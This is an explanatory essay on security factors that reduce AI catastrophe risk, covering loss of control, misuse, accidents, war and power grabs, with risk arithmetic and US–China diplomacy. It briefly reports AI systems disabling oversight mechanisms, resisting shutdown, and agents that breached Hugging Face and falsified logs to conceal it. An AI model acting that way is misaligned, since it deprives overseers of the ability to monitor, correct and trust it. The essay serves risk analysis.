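# Security factors that lower risk across AI catastrophe pathways

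## What a security factor is

A security factor is a condition of the world that makes catastrophe less likely, usually by several routes. Its opposite, a risk factor, makes catastrophe more likely. Both terms come from the study of existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or its long-term potential, but they apply equally well to lesser disasters that AI might cause.

Protecting model weights is an example of a security factor. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. A terrorist group with a stolen copy could strip out the training that makes the model refuse to help with a weapon. A rival state could skip the cost of training and close the gap with the leading developer, whose managers would then have a reason to hurry. A would-be dictator could run a private copy that no company or regulator monitors. *Misalignment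 or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) points out that people who steal the weights are in the same position as the designers were and can adapt the system to their own ends. Protecting the weights makes all three threats harder to carry out, and the people who do it don't need to know which one they will face.

### Five pathways

A pathway is a route from AI to catastrophe. Five of them cover most of what writers on the subject fear.

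Loss of control means that AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend, and people can no longer correct or stop them. The usual argument is that power and resources help with almost any goal, so a very capable system with the wrong goal has a reason to gather both and to resist shutdown. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call this argument credible but not yet established. They cite tests in which existing models tried to disable their oversight mechanisms as early signs.

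Misuse means deliberately using AI to cause mass harm. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, describes in its summary of catastrophic AI risks how researchers in 2022 used a medical research system to search for toxic molecules. The system generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents in a few hours, though someone would still have had to make them, which is harder than identifying them.

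In an accident, an AI system causes mass harm through error or malfunction, with no hostile intent by people and no lasting loss of control. CAIS mentions a small forerunner in which OpenAI researchers mistakenly modified a language model so that it produced "maximally bad output". Such a mistake does little harm in a laboratory but could kill people if the system ran a national power grid.

AI can also cause war or make it worse. CAIS describes a "flash war", in which automated weapons react to one another and a minor incident grows into a major conflict, much as trading programs contributed to the stock market's sudden plunge in 2010.

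The remaining pathway is the power grab, in which a person or small group uses AI to take and keep illegitimate control of a state or the world. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung imagine that a few people with sole control of a system smarter than everyone else might take over covertly, or have the system persuade a population to accept them as leaders.

Other authors categorize these risks differently. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung treat power grabs as a kind of misuse, and CAIS puts concentration of power under malicious use. According to Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’*, the first International AI Safety Report classed loss of control as a malfunction, alongside unreliability. But misuse and power grabs should still be listed separately, because some measures lower the risk of one while raising the risk of the other. For example, restricting a powerful model to a few vetted users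 keeps it from terrorists but also gives those users a capability nobody else has.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Under the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event ends humanity or permanently cripples it. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and interact, each weakening the institutions that would have absorbed the next, until a modest shock causes a collapse with no recovery. The paper illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040, in which fabricated media have ruined public debate, attackers have linked household devices into networks that strike power grids, surveillance has spread through democracies as well as dictatorships, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025.

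The scenario is a thought experiment that illustrates how catastrophe could happen slowly, without establishing how likely that is. If catastrophe can happen this way, general conditions matter more than they otherwise would, because sound institutions and spare capacity help at every stage of a long decline, while a defense against one kind of attack does little.

### Ord's definitions

A security factor is the opposite of a risk factor, and the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Existential risk factor* defines it as a factor that lowers the probability of existential catastrophe. The philosopher Toby Ord gave both terms their current meaning in *The Precipice* (2020). *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) adopts his definition of a risk factor as a situation or event that need not be an existential risk itself but can make existential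 catastrophe more likely or leave people less able to respond.

Ord took the idea from global health. Researchers who measure the world's burden of disease divide ill health by its immediate causes, such as cancer and heart attacks. They also ask how much ill health would disappear if nobody smoked, since smoking contributes to several diseases, or how many healthy years of life people lose to alcohol. People who studied existential risk had mostly divided it by immediate causes, such as asteroids, pandemics and AI, and Ord added the second method. In 80,000 Hours' *#72*, a podcast interview about the book, he asked how much of this century's existential risk would disappear if great-power war were impossible, and guessed about a tenth.

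The shares attributed to different factors overlap, so they need not add up to the whole. A man who smoked and drank may die of a cancer that he would have escaped by giving up either habit, and his death can then count towards the share of each. The analogy with epidemiology is limited because epidemiologists have millions of deaths to count, whereas there has been no AI catastrophe to count, so any figure for a factor's share of the risk is a judgement.

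### Neighbouring ideas

A security factor is useful in more than one possible future, while a safeguard protects against a particular threat. For example, a filter that makes a chatbot refuse questions about pathogens is a safeguard against misuse, and so is order screening by companies that sell synthetic DNA. Neither would help with a coup or a flash war, and neither would have any effect if nobody tried to build a pathogen. The difference is one of degree, so a broad enough safeguard can also count as a security factor.

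Existential security is something else again. Ord uses the phrase for a lasting state, "a place where existential risk is low and stays low", and his arithmetic explains the second half of it. Suppose humanity cut its risk to 1% per century and held it there. It would last another 100 centuries on average, which is short beside the 2,000 or so that it has behind it. Now suppose that each century also cut the risk by a tenth of its previous level, to 0.9%, then 0.81%, and so on. The chance of surviving every century, however many there are, is

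0.99 × 0.991 × 0.9919 × … ≈ 0.905.

A security factor lowers one or more of the risks in that series. Existential security is a property of the whole series.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses the term more narrowly in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, applying it only to loss of control. He names three security factors. Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely. Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how much risk a given development carries. Capability restraint is the ability to hold development back when safety requires it. In Carlsmith's terms, a developer's capability frontier is the most powerful system it has built so far, and its safety range ends at the most powerful system it could build safely. The task is to keep the frontier inside the range. Safety progress widens the range, risk evaluation identifies its limit, and capability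 restraint keeps the developer from exceeding that limit.

Carlsmith also adds "backdrop capacity", roughly how well a civilisation functions in general, which helps with safety progress, risk evaluation and restraint. Backdrop capacity is the closest to what Ord means by a security factor. Safety progress fits his meaning less well than restraint and risk evaluation, which come close because slower development and better-informed governments would affect much more than loss of control.

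### Two hard cases

Much of the progress in AI safety consists of alignment techniques, methods for making an AI system try to do what its designers or users want. These techniques lower the risk of loss of control, and probably of some accidents. But they can also help someone who wants to use AI to subjugate a country, because a long plan of that kind needs a system that follows orders reliably. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that many current techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, which they define to include power grabs. One such technique is constitutional AI, in which a language model supplies the feedback that human raters would otherwise give. They quote its developers' admission that the method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

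They do not think the conflict is built into the concept. Much depends on whose wishes the system serves. If it gives weight to everyone with a moral claim, there are no outsiders whose interests it ignores. It also matters whether the system shares only its operators' current goals or follows those goals as they change, because a scheme that takes years requires the latter. In practice, developers train their models to be harmless as well as helpful, which works against misuse, but a tiny amount of further training can undo the harmlessness. An alignment technique's effect on misuse therefore depends heavily on who can obtain the weights.

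On Ord's definition, an alignment technique is a security factor if it lowers total risk. Whether it does depends on which danger is larger, and that is disputed. Someone who worries mostly about runaway systems will say that it lowers the total, but someone who worries mostly about tyrants may disagree. It seems better to class an alignment technique as a safeguard against loss of control, with side effects, and to keep the term "security factor" for conditions whose value does not depend on that dispute.

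The absence of an AI race looks like a clearer example of a security factor. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen treat an arms race between technological superpowers as a risk factor. It could hinder international coordination, discourage safety precautions, increase investment in autonomous weapons and make armed conflict more likely, while drawing resources away from addressing other dangers. An AI race belongs with the risk factors because it harms people only through something else, such as a war or a system that a hurried developer failed to test. CAIS, however, lists "AI race" as one of four categories of catastrophic risk, alongside malicious use and rogue AIs.

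The absence of a race is a poor security factor unless we specify what replaces it. If a race raises the probability of catastrophe, its absence must lower it, but a race can be absent for different reasons. Two states may have agreed to slow down and check on each other, which reduces the pressure to cut corners without giving anyone a monopoly. Or one state may have won so decisively that nobody else is competing, which also reduces that pressure but leaves the winner well placed for a power grab. Stable relations and agreements that each side can verify are therefore more useful security factors than "no race".

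### Does the distinction depend on the question?

A thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, *On the difference between x-risks and x-risk factors*, raises a more basic objection. Suppose that Y is a risk factor for X, so that X is more probable given Y than it would otherwise be:

Pr(X | Y) > Pr(X).

It follows that Pr(Y | X) > Pr(Y). Both inequalities mean that X and Y occur together more often than they would if they were independent. We can't tell from the probabilities which is the risk and which is the factor.

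Some examples are hard to classify as either a direct risk or a risk factor. Climate change could in principle end civilisation, or it could leave people more exposed to other threats. Ord accepts that it can be both, and told Fitch in an interview for the *Los Angeles Review of Books* that it matters more as a risk factor than as a direct risk. If a pandemic killed most of humanity and a war then killed the survivors, it would seem arbitrary to call the war the real risk because it happened last.

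A reply in the same thread traces the puzzle to causation in general. When somebody pushes a sofa, the push makes it move, but the equation relating force to acceleration has no direction in it. Following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the reply supplies the direction by defining a cause as something one can act on to change something else. It also concedes that "factor" is partly a name for whatever lies outside one's own speciality. People who work on biological threats treat great-power conflict as an external factor, while people trying to prevent a nuclear war between India and Pakistan treat bioterrorism as one.

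The label is relative, then. The effect is not, provided that everyone fixes the same outcome. In Pearl's notation, S is a security factor for catastrophe C if

Pr(C | do(S)) < Pr(C | do(not S)),

where "do" means that someone brings the condition about, as opposed to merely observing it. The difference matters in practice. Fire engines gather where houses burn, and a country may hire more AI inspectors because its AI industry is dangerous, so a bare correlation could make a good security factor look harmful.

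Even with the outcome fixed, one of the proposed factors overlaps with one of the five pathways. Stable relations between great powers make war less likely almost by definition, so the claim worth testing is that they also reduce loss of control, misuse, accidents and power grabs.

### How far real candidates go

The definition alone is too broad. Ord told 80,000 Hours that better education might count as a security factor, and he called the concept dangerous for that reason. People could use it to justify whatever they already wanted to work on, which would draw attention away from specific, neglected risks and toward good causes in general. A factor worth studying should have a traceable effect on more than one pathway, and people should be able to strengthen it deliberately.

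Ideally, a security factor would lower the probability of all five pathways. Protected weights, the example that began this section, do not, because they keep intruders out but don't restrain people with lawful access. A head of state or a chief executive with that access can still attempt a power grab. Heavy secrecy may even help them by making it harder for outsiders to see what a developer is doing. A useful account of any factor therefore specifies whether it lowers or raises the probability of each pathway.

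The main candidates are these:

- stability between the great powers, above all the United States and China;
- the ability of states to reach agreements about AI and to verify them, which means checking compliance without having to trust the other side's word;
- what governments know about the work of frontier developers, the companies or state bodies that train the most capable models of the day;
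- information security at those developers;
- slower development of AI capabilities, and slower diffusion, the spread of a capability from its first developer to others and across society;
- the use of AI for defence;
- resilience, society's ability to limit damage, keep essential functions going and recover;
- limits on what AI systems may control, especially weapons, infrastructure and finance.

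Centralized AI development, which may reduce misuse while making a power grab easier, is harder to place on such a list.

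## How to measure a factor's effect on total risk

Ord measures a factor by subtraction. Estimate the total probability of existential catastrophe over some period, estimate it again supposing that someone has changed the factor, and take the difference:

effect = total risk as things stand − total risk with the factor changed.

A positive result means the change makes people safer. The subtraction works for removing a risk factor or strengthening a security factor. Both totals must refer to the same outcome and period.

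For example, Ord guesses that great-power war accounts for about a tenth of existential risk. In 2020 he put the total risk for the coming century at about one in six. A tenth of that is about 1.7 percentage points, so eliminating such war would lower the total from 16.7% to 15%. Both inputs are his judgements. As Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) note in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, his figure makes great-power war a much larger contributor than all natural risks combined. The method's main appeal is that it allows comparisons like this by expressing factors and direct risks in the same unit.

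A factor's measured effect depends on how much the factor is assumed to change. Ord compared the current chance of great-power war with no chance at all, which diplomacy can't achieve. If total risk fell in proportion to the chance of war, a treaty that cut that chance by a fifth would lower total risk by about a third of a percentage point. Ord's comparison also leaves out how much effort the change would take, so a factor with a huge measured effect can still be a poor one to work on. *A critique of The Precipice*, a response to Ord's book by four participants in an exercise in constructive criticism, says that he gives much space to the size of each risk and hardly any to its tractability, or how much progress a given effort would make.

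### Combining five pathways

Most security factors act on several pathways at once, so measuring them requires a way to get from the separate pathways to a total. Let pᵢ be the probability that pathway i leads to catastrophe during the period. The chance of avoiding that catastrophe is 1 − pᵢ, and the chance of avoiding all of them is the product of those terms. Total risk is whatever remains:

P = 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ),

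where Π means "multiply together". The formula holds if the pathways are independent, which means that learning whether one catastrophe had happened would tell us nothing about the others.

The table applies the formula to invented numbers. They illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates of anything.

| Pathway | As things stand | Every pathway cut by a quarter | Loss of control halved | Four cut by a quarter, power grab doubled |
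|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 4% | 3% | 2% | 3% |
| Misuse | 3% | 2.25% | 3% | 2.25% |
| Power grab | 3% | 2.25% | 3% | 6% |
| War | 2% | 1.5% | 2% | 1.5% |
| Accident | 1% | 0.75% | 1% | 0.75% |
| **Total** | **12.4%** | **9.4%** | **10.5%** | **12.9%** |

Halving the largest pathway lowers total risk by 1.8 percentage points, while a broad factor that cuts every pathway by a quarter lowers it by 3. A safeguard aimed only at loss of control would have to cut that pathway by about four fifths, from 4% to 0.7%, to match the broad factor.

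This ranking depends on the starting numbers. Cutting the risk from every pathway by a quarter removes about a quarter of the total. Halving the risk from one pathway removes more than that only if the pathway makes up more than about half of the total. Someone who thinks that loss of control accounts for most of the danger should therefore prefer the narrow safeguard in this example. The ranking is less sensitive to errors that affect every pathway alike. If all five starting numbers were twice as high, the broad factor would still reduce total risk more.

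The real pathways are not independent. A war could push a government into deploying systems that it hasn't tested, and a power grab could start a war. However the pathways depend on each other, the total can't be less than 4%, the largest single entry. It would be that low only if the other four catastrophes always happened alongside a loss of control. The total can't exceed 13%, the sum of the entries, which would require that no two catastrophes ever coincide. The formula's 12.4% is near the top of that range because small independent risks seldom coincide.

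Multiplying the chances of surviving each risk matters more when the risks are larger. Adam Elga, Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths ran an experiment in which people divided a fixed budget among several independent existential risks. Suppose humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one threat and a 40% chance of surviving another. Raising the 4% to 9% is better than raising the 40% to 80%, because the chance of surviving both becomes 3.6% (9% × 40%) rather than 3.2% (4% × 80%). On average, participants spread their money more evenly than they should have, giving too little to the threats that humanity was least likely to survive.

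The effect nearly disappears for risks the size of those in the table. In a discussion of the experiment, Elga calculated that a small improvement against a threat with a 90% survival chance is worth 10% more than the same improvement against one with a 99% chance. For loss of control and accidents in the table, the difference is about 3%. Adding up the percentage points saved on each pathway is therefore accurate enough for most purposes, unless someone believes that one pathway is very likely to end in catastrophe.

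### When one sign flips

The last column of the table describes a factor that cuts the risk from four of the five pathways by a quarter but doubles the probability of a power grab, so total risk rises to 12.9%. If the same factor raised the probability of a power grab by only a quarter, from 3% to 3.75%, total risk would fall to 10.8%. That reduction is only about half as large as the one from a factor with no such side effect. The break-even point lies between these two cases, and it matters most for centralized AI development.

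Counting the pathways where a factor lowers risk is a bad way to judge the factor, because its effect on total risk also depends on how much risk each pathway contributes and how much the factor lowers it.

Mixed effects are common outside AI too. *No Place to Hide?*, a study of which places could best withstand global catastrophes, finds that isolation, self-sufficiency, good government and decentralization help most often. Many of these qualities are in tension with one another, and no place is resilient against every kind of catastrophe. Australia does well across the widest range, but even Australia would need international trade and cooperation. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), recommend coordination between countries to prevent wars and other collective failures, but add in a note that it can make countries more interdependent.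 If countries manage this interdependence badly, one country's failure can spread more easily to the rest.

### Layers of protection

A factor can also act at different stages of the same pathway. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues divide humanity's protection against extinction into three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience lets enough people survive and recover if it does. A threat causes extinction only if it gets through all three, with probability

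p = c × g × e.

Here c is the probability that the threat causes a catastrophe, g is the probability that such a catastrophe becomes global, and e is the probability that a global catastrophe ends in extinction.

For an engineered virus with invented values of 20%, 30% and 50%, the product is 3%. Halving any of the three numbers brings it down to 1.5%, so the same proportional improvement lowers risk equally in any layer. Equal absolute reductions have different effects. Cutting c by ten points, from 20% to 10%, lowers risk by 1.5 points, but cutting e by ten points, from 50% to 40%, lowers it by only 0.6. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise asking which number people can halve the most times with a given budget.

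Sometimes one layer can barely be improved. A large asteroid strike does global damage at once, so g is close to 1 and nobody can lower it much. The money is better spent on deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies. Where all three layers have a reasonable chance of working, the cheap improvements to any one of them soon run out, so a large budget should be split among all three.

The layers of defense most likely to work differ between AI pathways. An epidemic caused by AI misuse spreads gradually, giving health authorities time to act, and isolated communities may escape it. A hostile AI system trying to kill everyone could search for survivors and anticipate their plans, so the resilience layer might be much weaker against it. A factor that improves recovery from disasters may therefore reduce the risk from misuse a lot, but the risk from the worst forms of loss of control only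 a little.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also give a reason to care about risk factors that couldn't kill everyone by themselves. A war that stays regional can still damage the cooperation between states that prevention and response both depend on. If one change makes c, g and e each a fifth larger, p rises by 73%, since 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 is 1.728. Likewise, a security factor that cuts each of the three by a fifth nearly halves p.

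### Survival stories

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, use layers to estimate the chance that AI destroys humanity. They ask what would have to go right for people to survive and describe four possibilities, which they call survival stories:

- technical plateau: scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful;
- cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so;
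- alignment: extremely powerful systems emerge, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity;
- oversight: people reliably detect and disable the systems whose goals would lead them to do it.

Humanity survives if any one of these comes true. The paper compares them to slices of Swiss cheese, where a disaster gets through only if the holes line up. It calculates the chance of doom by multiplying the probability that the technical plateau fails by the probability that the ban fails given that the plateau has failed, and so on through alignment and oversight.

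If each of the four layers has a 50% chance of working once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of doom is 6.25%. An optimist who gives each layer a 90% chance gets 0.01%, and a pessimist who gives each 10% gets 66%. Their estimates of each layer's chance of failing differ by a factor of nine, so over four layers their estimates of doom differ by a factor of 6,561. Mixed estimates fall in between. Someone who puts most hope in alignment might arrive at 21.6%, and someone who hopes mainly for a ban might arrive at 47.9%.

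Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the chance of doom is significant, at least 5% or so, because a lower estimate requires considerable confidence. A person who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance would still need to give alignment and oversight a combined chance of at least 75% to keep the chance of doom to 5%. The conclusion depends on these inputs, so a reader who finds 90% reasonable for each layer can accept the method and reject the conclusion. The totals also use an unusual definition of doom. It covers a few thousand years and includes extinction, a drastic fall in population, and a world in which people can no longer make meaningful choices, so the totals can't simply replace those in the five-pathway table.

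The probability of alignment failure used in the multiplication must be estimated for a world in which no scientific barrier emerged and attempts at a ban failed. A ban might fail because states are racing each other, and developers in a race may spend less time on alignment. In that case, using an estimate for an average future would underestimate total risk.

One layer can also undermine another. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a system in 2030 that could destroy a small city. A safety technology stops it, so there is little pressure to halt development. Ten years later, a stronger system gets around the same technology and destroys humanity. If the city had been destroyed, governments might have banned further research. The authors don't conclude that people should let accidents happen. Preventing an accident saves lives and may hardly change the odds of a ban. But on this account, accident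 prevention could lower one risk while raising a larger one, and nobody knows how to quantify the second effect.

### Common-cause failure

Counting layers overstates safety when a single event can disable more than one of them. Engineers call this common-cause failure. Suppose two safeguards each fail 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, they fail together 1% of the time.

Now suppose that half of each safeguard's failures come from one shared cause. The shared cause occurs 5% of the time and disables both. In the remaining 95% of cases, each safeguard fails for reasons of its own about 5.3% of the time, which keeps its overall failure rate at 10%. The probability that both fail is

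0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053 × 0.053 ≈ 5.3%.

That is more than five times the rate for independent safeguards, even though each safeguard looks as reliable as before when tested separately. Adding a third safeguard with the same weakness would barely help, because all three would fail together 5% of the time, compared with 0.1% if they were independent. Removing the shared cause would lower the joint failure rate for the original two to about 0.3%.

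The theft of model weights could be a shared cause of this kind, because it defeats both the refusals trained into the model and the monitoring of user requests. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out more broadly that the failures of essential institutions may become correlated if those institutions depend on the same models or infrastructure. They add that prevention and resilience could fail together, because the institutions that prevent a catastrophe may also be the ones people would need to recover from it.

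Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cite the deadliest accident in aviation history, a collision between two planes on a runway at Tenerife. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted traffic to Tenerife, and the congestion kept planes from using separate routes for taxiing and takeoff. The attackers did not target either plane, but their attack removed the precaution that would have kept them apart. The same paper gives a smaller example of an organisation that stores its plan for a power cut on its computers.

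Correlation between safeguards thus raises total risk, whereas correlation between pathways lowers it. More catastrophes happen when safeguards tend to fail in the same possible futures, but when the catastrophes themselves tend to happen in the same futures, fewer futures contain any catastrophe. Much of the value of a security factor may come from removing a shared cause of safeguard failures, and a calculation that treats the safeguards as independent will leave out that value.

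### What nobody can measure

History gives some guidance on natural risks. If nature had posed a 1% risk of extinction in each of humanity's 2,000 or so centuries, the chance of surviving this long would have been about two in a billion, so the true risk per century must be much lower. There is no comparable record for AI. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, finds far more uncertainty about threats that people create than about natural ones, because the data on natural threats are better.

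Forecasting skill doesn't make up for the lack of reliable probabilities. *A critique of The Precipice* calls Ord's mathematics for combining risks very solid but objects to the numbers that go into it. It says there is no evidence of useful forecasting more than about five years ahead, and that forecasters of unprecedented events get little feedback to help them improve. Its authors disagreed about whether unreliable probabilities are better than none.

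Ord's estimate of the risk from AI shows how much can depend on a single guess. In the interview with Wiblin and colleagues, he gave a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20% chance that they lose control of their future if they do, which multiply to 10%. Changing the 20% to 40% would double the result to 20%, and no observation so far can settle which guess is right.

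*Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's warning that his numbers are meant to show "the right order of magnitude", and he thought each could easily be three times too high or too low. If the same margin applied both to his one in six and to the tenth of it that he attributed to great-power war, eliminating such war could lower total risk by anything from 0.2 to 15 percentage points. The low figure would still exceed his estimate for all natural risks, about one in 10,000, so his comparison would hold even though the size of the effect would remain almost unknown.

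Even with better estimates of each pathway, a factor's effect would still depend on how far other factors are already in place. Suppose that either of two factors would halve a pathway's 4% risk. Each would lower the risk by two percentage points on its own, but together they would lower it by three, not four, because the second factor has only 2% left to halve. Factors can also have a larger combined effect than their separate effects add up to. Inspectors who can discover a dangerous training run and a government with the authority to stop it each achieve nothing without the other. With both in place, the risk might fall from 4% to 2%, even though Ord's subtraction gives zero for either one alone.

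## Great-power stability and US–China relations

Great powers are states with worldwide interests and the military strength to defend them. The two that matter most for AI are the United States and China. Stability between them requires that neither expects an attack soon and that a dispute or accident is unlikely to grow into a war, but it does not require friendship. Its value as a security factor depends largely on how tension affects the four pathways other than war.

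### What tension does to each pathway

A government that fears falling behind in AI has a reason to hurry its developers, or at least not to slow them down. Testing is one of the few parts of the schedule that developers can shorten without making a model less capable. Shorter testing makes people less likely to notice any unintended goals before they connect the model to important systems, which raises the risk of losing control of it. Public statements show the first step. In September 2026, US President Donald Trump and Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed on an alert system for AI incidents, but Trump also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The later steps are inferences. Nobody has measured how much international tension shortens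 testing, and competing companies would hurry each other even without it.

Accidents become more likely when armed forces adopt AI before it is reliable. They can spend years testing a system while war seems remote, but when war seems close they may accept one that sometimes fails, particularly if they suspect that the enemy already has a similar one. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council think tank says that China's military has sought to use AI to act faster than its adversaries. He warns that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. He also says that concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could start or prolong a war are still lacking.

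Tension between the United States and China obstructs cooperation against AI misuse because a useful warning reveals something about its sender. If American officials learned that a terrorist group was using a Chinese model to design a pathogen, they might have to tell Beijing how they found out and which of the model's capabilities worried them. A government that expects a war may prefer to keep both secret. Even so, each country can screen synthetic DNA orders at home, and rivals do cooperate against criminals whom neither wants to protect. Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, reports that Xi praised joint work with the United States against drugs and online fraud in the same week that his ministries were protesting new American restrictions on chips.

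An AI incident can also start a war if one side misreads it. AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, have already entered computers without permission. VOA describes how nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models penetrated Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to conceal it. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If the portal had been Chinese, Chinese investigators would have found an intrusion by American software. The US government would have called it an accident, but it might have said the same about a deliberate attack, so China would have had trouble telling which it was.

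How Beijing interprets such an intrusion depends on what it expected beforehand. If the evidence is ten times more likely after an American attack than after an American accident, a government that had put the chance of an attack at 1% would raise it to 9%, while one that had put it at 20% would raise it to 71% and might retaliate.

Tension also helps would-be dictators at home. A war scare gives a leader reasons, some of them good, to put AI projects under secret central control, suspend ordinary oversight and treat critics as disloyal, all of which would also help in a power grab. In 1952, during the Korean War, US President Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him within two months, and he obeyed. A leader whose AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials would depend less on people who might refuse illegal orders,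 and so would have less reason to obey a court.

These effects can matter even if each is small. In the invented five-pathway example, cutting the risk from every pathway by a tenth lowers total risk more than halving the probability of war does.

### Clare's model

In 2022, the researcher Stephen Clare modelled the link between great-power conflict and existential risk, covering the United States, China, India and Russia. He described three ways such conflict could raise the risk. Tension can make other risks worse without any fighting. A war can directly cause an existential disaster through nuclear or newer weapons. A war that people survive can also leave them exposed to a second disaster, or to a victor that imposes its rule permanently.

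Clare put the chance of a serious, direct conflict between great powers by 2100 at about 35%, the chance of a war deadlier than the Second World War at about 10%, and the chance of an existential disaster at 1–2%. The last figure is close to the 1.7% that follows from Ord's guesses, but the agreement is weak evidence because both relied on judgement and Clare knew Ord's figure.

Over 99% of the risk in Clare's model comes from future weapons, which he did not try to identify. He estimated the probability of each step in that route with and without a war:

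| Step | Without a great-power war | With one |
|---|---|---|
| States develop the new weapons | over 50% | over 50% |
| Someone deploys them, on purpose or by accident | 5–30% | 30–70% |
| Their deployment causes an existential disaster | 0.1–15% | 0.5–25% |

Using the middle of each range, a 50% chance of new weapons and a 35% chance of war, the total risk is roughly 1.5%. About 1.1 points of that come from futures with a war and 0.4 from futures without one. If war were impossible, the total would still be about 0.7%, because states would keep inventing weapons and might release them. Abolishing war would therefore remove a little over half of this risk. The other routes in the model hardly change the result. Clare put the chance of a permanent victor's regime at about 1 in 10,000 even if a war occurs, and the chance of a second disaster that kills the survivors at about the same.

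He left the first route, tension without war, out of the calculation because he was too uncertain about it. This route matters most for AI, since loss of control, misuse, accidents and power grabs can all happen while the great powers are at peace. The model's 1–2% is therefore a poor guide to the value of better relations.

Clare was unsure whether tension raises or lowers risk on balance. States that fear attack invest in defensive technology, which may also protect them from accidents. Countries in a divided world also try a wider range of policies. He suggested that the Covid-19 pandemic might have been worse if every country had followed the approach of a country like the United States. This second argument is strongest where a country mostly suffers from its own mistakes, and much weaker for an engineered virus or an AI system that has escaped human control, because either could spread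 from the least careful country to all the others.

Reducing tension can create other risks, depending on how a country does it. Clare considers a power that cares more than its rivals about the long-term future and cuts its military budget to calm them. War becomes less likely, but if it comes anyway, a worse government is more likely to win and make its rule permanent. In his model, this danger is too small to change the conclusion. Someone who thinks AI makes permanent rule much easier would give it more weight.

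### Stability through threats of sabotage

Deterrence could also provide stability, even without better relations. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name alludes to mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could destroy it in return. Under MAIM, if a state tries to dominate the others by building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people in nearly every field), its rivals sabotage the project. They might first spy on it, then corrupt a training run through a covert cyberattack. If that failed, they could openly attack the data centres. Each state knows this and so does not try. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the great powers are already roughly in this position.

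The argument depends on four premises:

- States see a rival's superintelligence as a threat to their survival. If the rival controls it, it can dominate them, and if the rival loses control, everyone is in danger.
- They can detect the attempt early enough.
- They can stop it, or delay it for long enough to matter.
- The state making the attempt believes they will act, and would sooner hold back than fight.

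If all four hold, MAIM lowers the risk of loss of control and of one state seizing power over the world, without requiring states to trust their rivals. It does little to reduce the risk from terrorists or from accidents with ordinary systems.

One weakness of MAIM is that attempts at dominance are hard to detect. An underground nuclear test shakes the ground, but a data centre training a dangerous model looks much like one serving customers, and a decisive advance may come from a better algorithm that needs no new building. No obvious line separates a strong commercial model from an attempt at dominance, so a state may miss a real attempt and fail to deter it, or attack a harmless business by mistake. Supporters can answer that the largest projects use enormous amounts of power and employ many people, so spies should be able to find out what they are doing. But the security a developer needs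 to protect its model weights from thieves will also keep out these spies, so better information security could weaken MAIM.

Escalation is the more serious problem with mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Under mutual assured destruction, a state retaliates after an attack, whereas MAIM requires it to attack first, by sabotaging AI development on the territory of a rival that may have nuclear weapons. If the developer has copies of its model elsewhere, the sabotage may delay it by only a few months, and the attacker must then choose between giving up and hitting harder. A state that expects its rival to disperse or bury its data centres also has a reason to strike early. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear facilities in 1963 and 1964, before China had tested a bomb, and decided against it. Attacking Chinese data centres today would be far more dangerous, so the threat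 is less credible.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend measures to contain this danger, including building data centres far from cities and establishing a clear understanding of how each side would escalate. States would have to talk to each other to reach that understanding, so even a system based on threats needs working communication between rivals.

### The summits of 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026 and planned a fourth meeting for December. At the first meeting, in Beijing, they agreed to start new talks on AI safety. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports that former officials think such talks give Washington valuable insight into Chinese advances and vulnerabilities. Beijing presumably sees this too, which gives it a reason to disclose little.

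US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, notes that US controls on chip exports were not part of those talks. At their Washington summit a few days later, Trump and Xi agreed to set up an AI safety channel and hold a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits. The two governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ mainly in wording, with the White House using "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued its working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

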